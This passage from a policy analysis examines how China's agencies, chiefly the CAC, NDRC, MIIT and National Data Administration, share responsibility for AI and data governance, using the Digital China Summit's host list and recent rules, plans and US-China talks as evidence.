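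Xu (2023), in *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China*, took a middle position. Xu, a communication scholar at Deakin University in Australia, described the CAC and the NDA as "two wings" of data governance, one for security and one for the economy. Xu thought the CAC already had more security work than it could easily handle and little capacity left to promote the data economy. But Xu found the boundary between the two agencies unclear and expected the NDA to take over some security tasks. Xu also noted that the NDRC had led a 20-agency coordinating group on the digital economy since July 2022. Because the planners already had a leading role, the 2023 reform looks less like a sudden change of direction.

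Xu also predicted that the two agencies would issue policies together, and they have. The *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024 to 2026) has the National Data Administration as first author and the CAC as second, ahead of MOST and the MIIT.

The *Journal*'s forecast has proved less accurate. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the NDA as focusing on the commercial and development sides of data policy. Much of the agency's work has gone into a national data market. At the end of 2025, the agency's head, Liu Liehong, said that at least 4,000 exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants were connected, offering more than 13,000 products and services.

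The early label is still in use. MLex's *China unveils draft plan to build high-quality datasets to boost AI development* (2026) called the NDA "China's top data regulator" in a report on a plan to increase the supply of data. The NDA can impose some restrictions. In June 2026 it and two other agencies reportedly limited the building of small data centres, but that is closer to industrial planning than to policing how companies handle data.

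### Who does what on AI

The division of work on AI is fairly clear from what each agency has recently issued or announced.

| Agency | Main work on AI | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Binding rules, enforcement and the safety framework | Rules on human-like AI services, 10 April 2026 |
| NDRC | Coordination of AI policy, including AI Plus | State Council opinions on AI Plus, 21 August 2025 |
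| MIIT | Industrial uses and technical standards | Announcement of nearly 200 key AI standards, 26 August 2026 |
| NDA | Training datasets and data infrastructure | Draft plan for industry datasets, 15 April 2026 |

The CAC has kept issuing rules since it lost its planning duties. Its generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. In April 2026 it led the publication of rules for AI services that imitate people, such as companion chatbots. It also runs a registration system for AI services. Carnegie counts 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

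Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* reported on 2 September 2026 that cyberspace authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content in a campaign against the misuse of AI, and had acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. These are the CAC's own figures, and much of the campaign concerned online content, its traditional field. But ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu also tightened their review of chatbot inputs and outputs, so the CAC's reach extends to the companies that build the models.

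The host list orders the agencies differently from the April 2026 rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists the CAC as the first signatory, followed by the NDRC, the MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The NDA did not sign. When the summit opened nineteen days later, the NDRC was listed first, the NDA second and the CAC third. The agency responsible for the subject seems to go first, whether the subject is chatbot rules, a data plan or a conference on Digital China, and nothing suggests that power shifted between the two dates.

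The CAC's work on AI has also widened. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and for years the CAC concentrated on "content security", meaning political control of what AI systems produce. Sheehan describes a broader agenda over the past two years or so in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the US and China agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. The CAC and the bodies under it now also deal with psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

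The AI Safety Governance Framework sets out this broader agenda. China's cybersecurity standards committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee the country's most influential AI standards body. Version 2.0, released a year earlier, already gave a lot of attention to extreme risks such as the loss of human control over AI.

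Under version 3.0, companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, while government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the CAC's technical centres, who says experts still need to test regularly for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check how strong models' safeguards are. The framework is not a regulation, but Sheehan reports that its list of risks now guides the drafting of new technical standards.

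The NDRC's role is the best evidence for the broad reading. The State Council's opinions on AI Plus, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, assign the NDRC "overall coordination" of the programme. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The opinions also call for better safety assessment and registration of AI applications, but they do not assign that work to the NDRC.

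The NDRC's influence goes beyond AI Plus. According to Sheehan, China's leaders asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, though they never announced this. Sheehan had heard that an NDRC deputy head leads a working group to do this, but could not confirm it, and it is unclear how well the coordination works. In July 2026, the NDRC and other departments also issued a plan for global cooperation on AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

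The CAC does not have sole authority even over AI safety. In 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, an alliance of existing institutions, as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan was told that it comes under the NDRC.

The NDRC has risen both in AI policy and on the summit's host list. The same worry about economic growth may be behind both, but they are separate developments. The 2023 reform moved duties for data and Digital China, but not the coordination of AI policy. The NDRC does have influence over AI, but its first place on the host list is weak evidence of that.

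**The MIIT** works on AI in industry. At the press conference on 26 August 2026, vice-minister Xin Guobin described AI as largely integrated across the industrial chain, from research and design to quality inspection and maintenance. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) also reports that several cities are trying out ethics reviews for AI. The ministry signs the CAC's AI regulations too, and its institutes do much of the technical work behind them. It has done this work without always being a host of the summit, and was missing from the 2024 list.

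**The National Data Administration (NDA)** concentrates on the data that AI developers need. Its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) gives it the job of coordinating work on datasets for particular industries and sets targets for the end of 2028. One priority is data for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, which developers can't simply collect from the internet.

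The 15 April 2026 version was a draft, and the public had one week to comment. The NDA issued the final plan on 3 June and published it on 8 June. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) found the final plan more cautious than the draft and suggested that officials were struggling with intellectual property in AI data.

The summit took place between the two versions, and the NDA used it to advance the same project. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* that a national platform for cataloguing and managing datasets began a trial there on 29 April, under the NDA's guidance. The agency also works on infrastructure for storing, moving and processing data. It wants to extend a national network to large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and finish most of the construction by 2029.

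Hoffman's article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, also raises a problem for the broad reading. Official standards bar these datasets from containing material that violates "socialist core values". The plan covers public security and the social credit system as well as farming and health care. Hoffman concludes that it serves political control as much as economic growth. Even if the two purposes do not carry equal weight, a move from the CAC to the NDA is not simply a move from security to economics.

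The agencies also share people. Sheehan writes that the NDA's first director, Liu, came from the CAC, perhaps as a political compromise. Liu was chairing China Unicom a few months before the NDA opened, so any CAC post must have come earlier. But a director who had worked at both agencies would be more consistent with the two dividing the work than with a defeat for the CAC.

### Where the host list misleads

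MOST's place on the host list has almost no relation to its role in AI. The ministry led the implementation of China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Carnegie identifies MOST as the key AI agency from 2017 to early 2020, but the ministry hosted none of the summits in those years. It became a host in 2022, after the CAC had overtaken it, and left the list in 2025.

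MOST still has influence even though it is not a host. It is now less involved in domestic AI rules, but it funds major national projects and advises the leadership on science and technology through a Party commission. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who spoke at the 2024 and 2026 summits, chairs that commission, so MOST has direct access to the summit's most senior guest.

Other important bodies have never been hosts. The foreign ministry led China's delegation at the May 2024 talks with the US on AI in Geneva. Sheehan lists the other Chinese participants in their official order: MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, the MIIT and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The NDA was not among them, though its parent, the NDRC, was. The NDA was second on the host list of the seventh summit, held that same month, and the MIIT was not on it.

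A foreign ministry would normally lead talks with another government, so the delegation's makeup doesn't show which agencies have the most power within China either. Having the foreign ministry lead may have limited the discussion. Carnegie reports that the US sent some of its most technical AI specialists to talk about safety, while the Chinese delegation had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

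By 2026 the talks had moved to a different channel. In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the two countries had discussed AI in their regular economic and trade consultations. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported plans for another round in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Sheehan had suggested the NDRC as a logical leader for the Chinese side, partly because of its ties to He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles economic talks with the US, but recommended the CAC for technical discussions about testing advanced models.

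Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that it is hard to name one counterpart because neither government has an institution that combines technical testing, national security authority, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders. If that is right, China has no single agency in charge of AI, so the first name on a host list can't identify one.

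The list also leaves out the Party bodies above the agencies. According to Sheehan, Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, now chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, though other accounts still name Xi. Either way, the CAC has close access to the Party's top leadership, even though it is listed third among the summit's hosts.

### The CAC's other conference

The CAC is no longer listed first among the hosts of the Digital China Summit, but it still hosts a major event of its own, the World Internet Conference, in Wuzhen, in the eastern province of Zhejiang.

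The organization behind the World Internet Conference is also active in Fujian, where it held the Digital Silk Road Development Forum in July 2025 with the province as its partner. Li Shulei, the Party's publicity chief, attended. He had been the main speaker at the 2023 Digital China Summit, the last one the CAC led.

One official's attendance at one forum is weak evidence, but it fits the narrow reading that the CAC and the publicity officials close to it gave up the lead at a planning event and remained active elsewhere.

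### AI safety at the summit

The summit is a policy and trade fair, not an AI safety forum. Its organizers list four functions for it, none of which is safety, and the 2026 theme was innovation in digital and intelligent technology.

Some sessions touched on subjects close to AI safety. The sub-forum on AI agents, hosted by the CAC and the MIIT, was a natural place to discuss risks, given the CAC's recent interest in them. But it was one of 53 sessions, and its topic alone does not make it a safety session, because AI Plus has targets for spreading agents through the economy. The Great Wall Cup, a student competition, is about cybersecurity, which overlaps with AI safety but does not cover questions such as whether people can keep control of advanced systems.

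China's main official statement on those questions comes out at a different event. The standards committee released version 3.0 of the safety framework at the opening of the 2026 National Cybersecurity Awareness Week, and version 2.0 came out at the same event a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.
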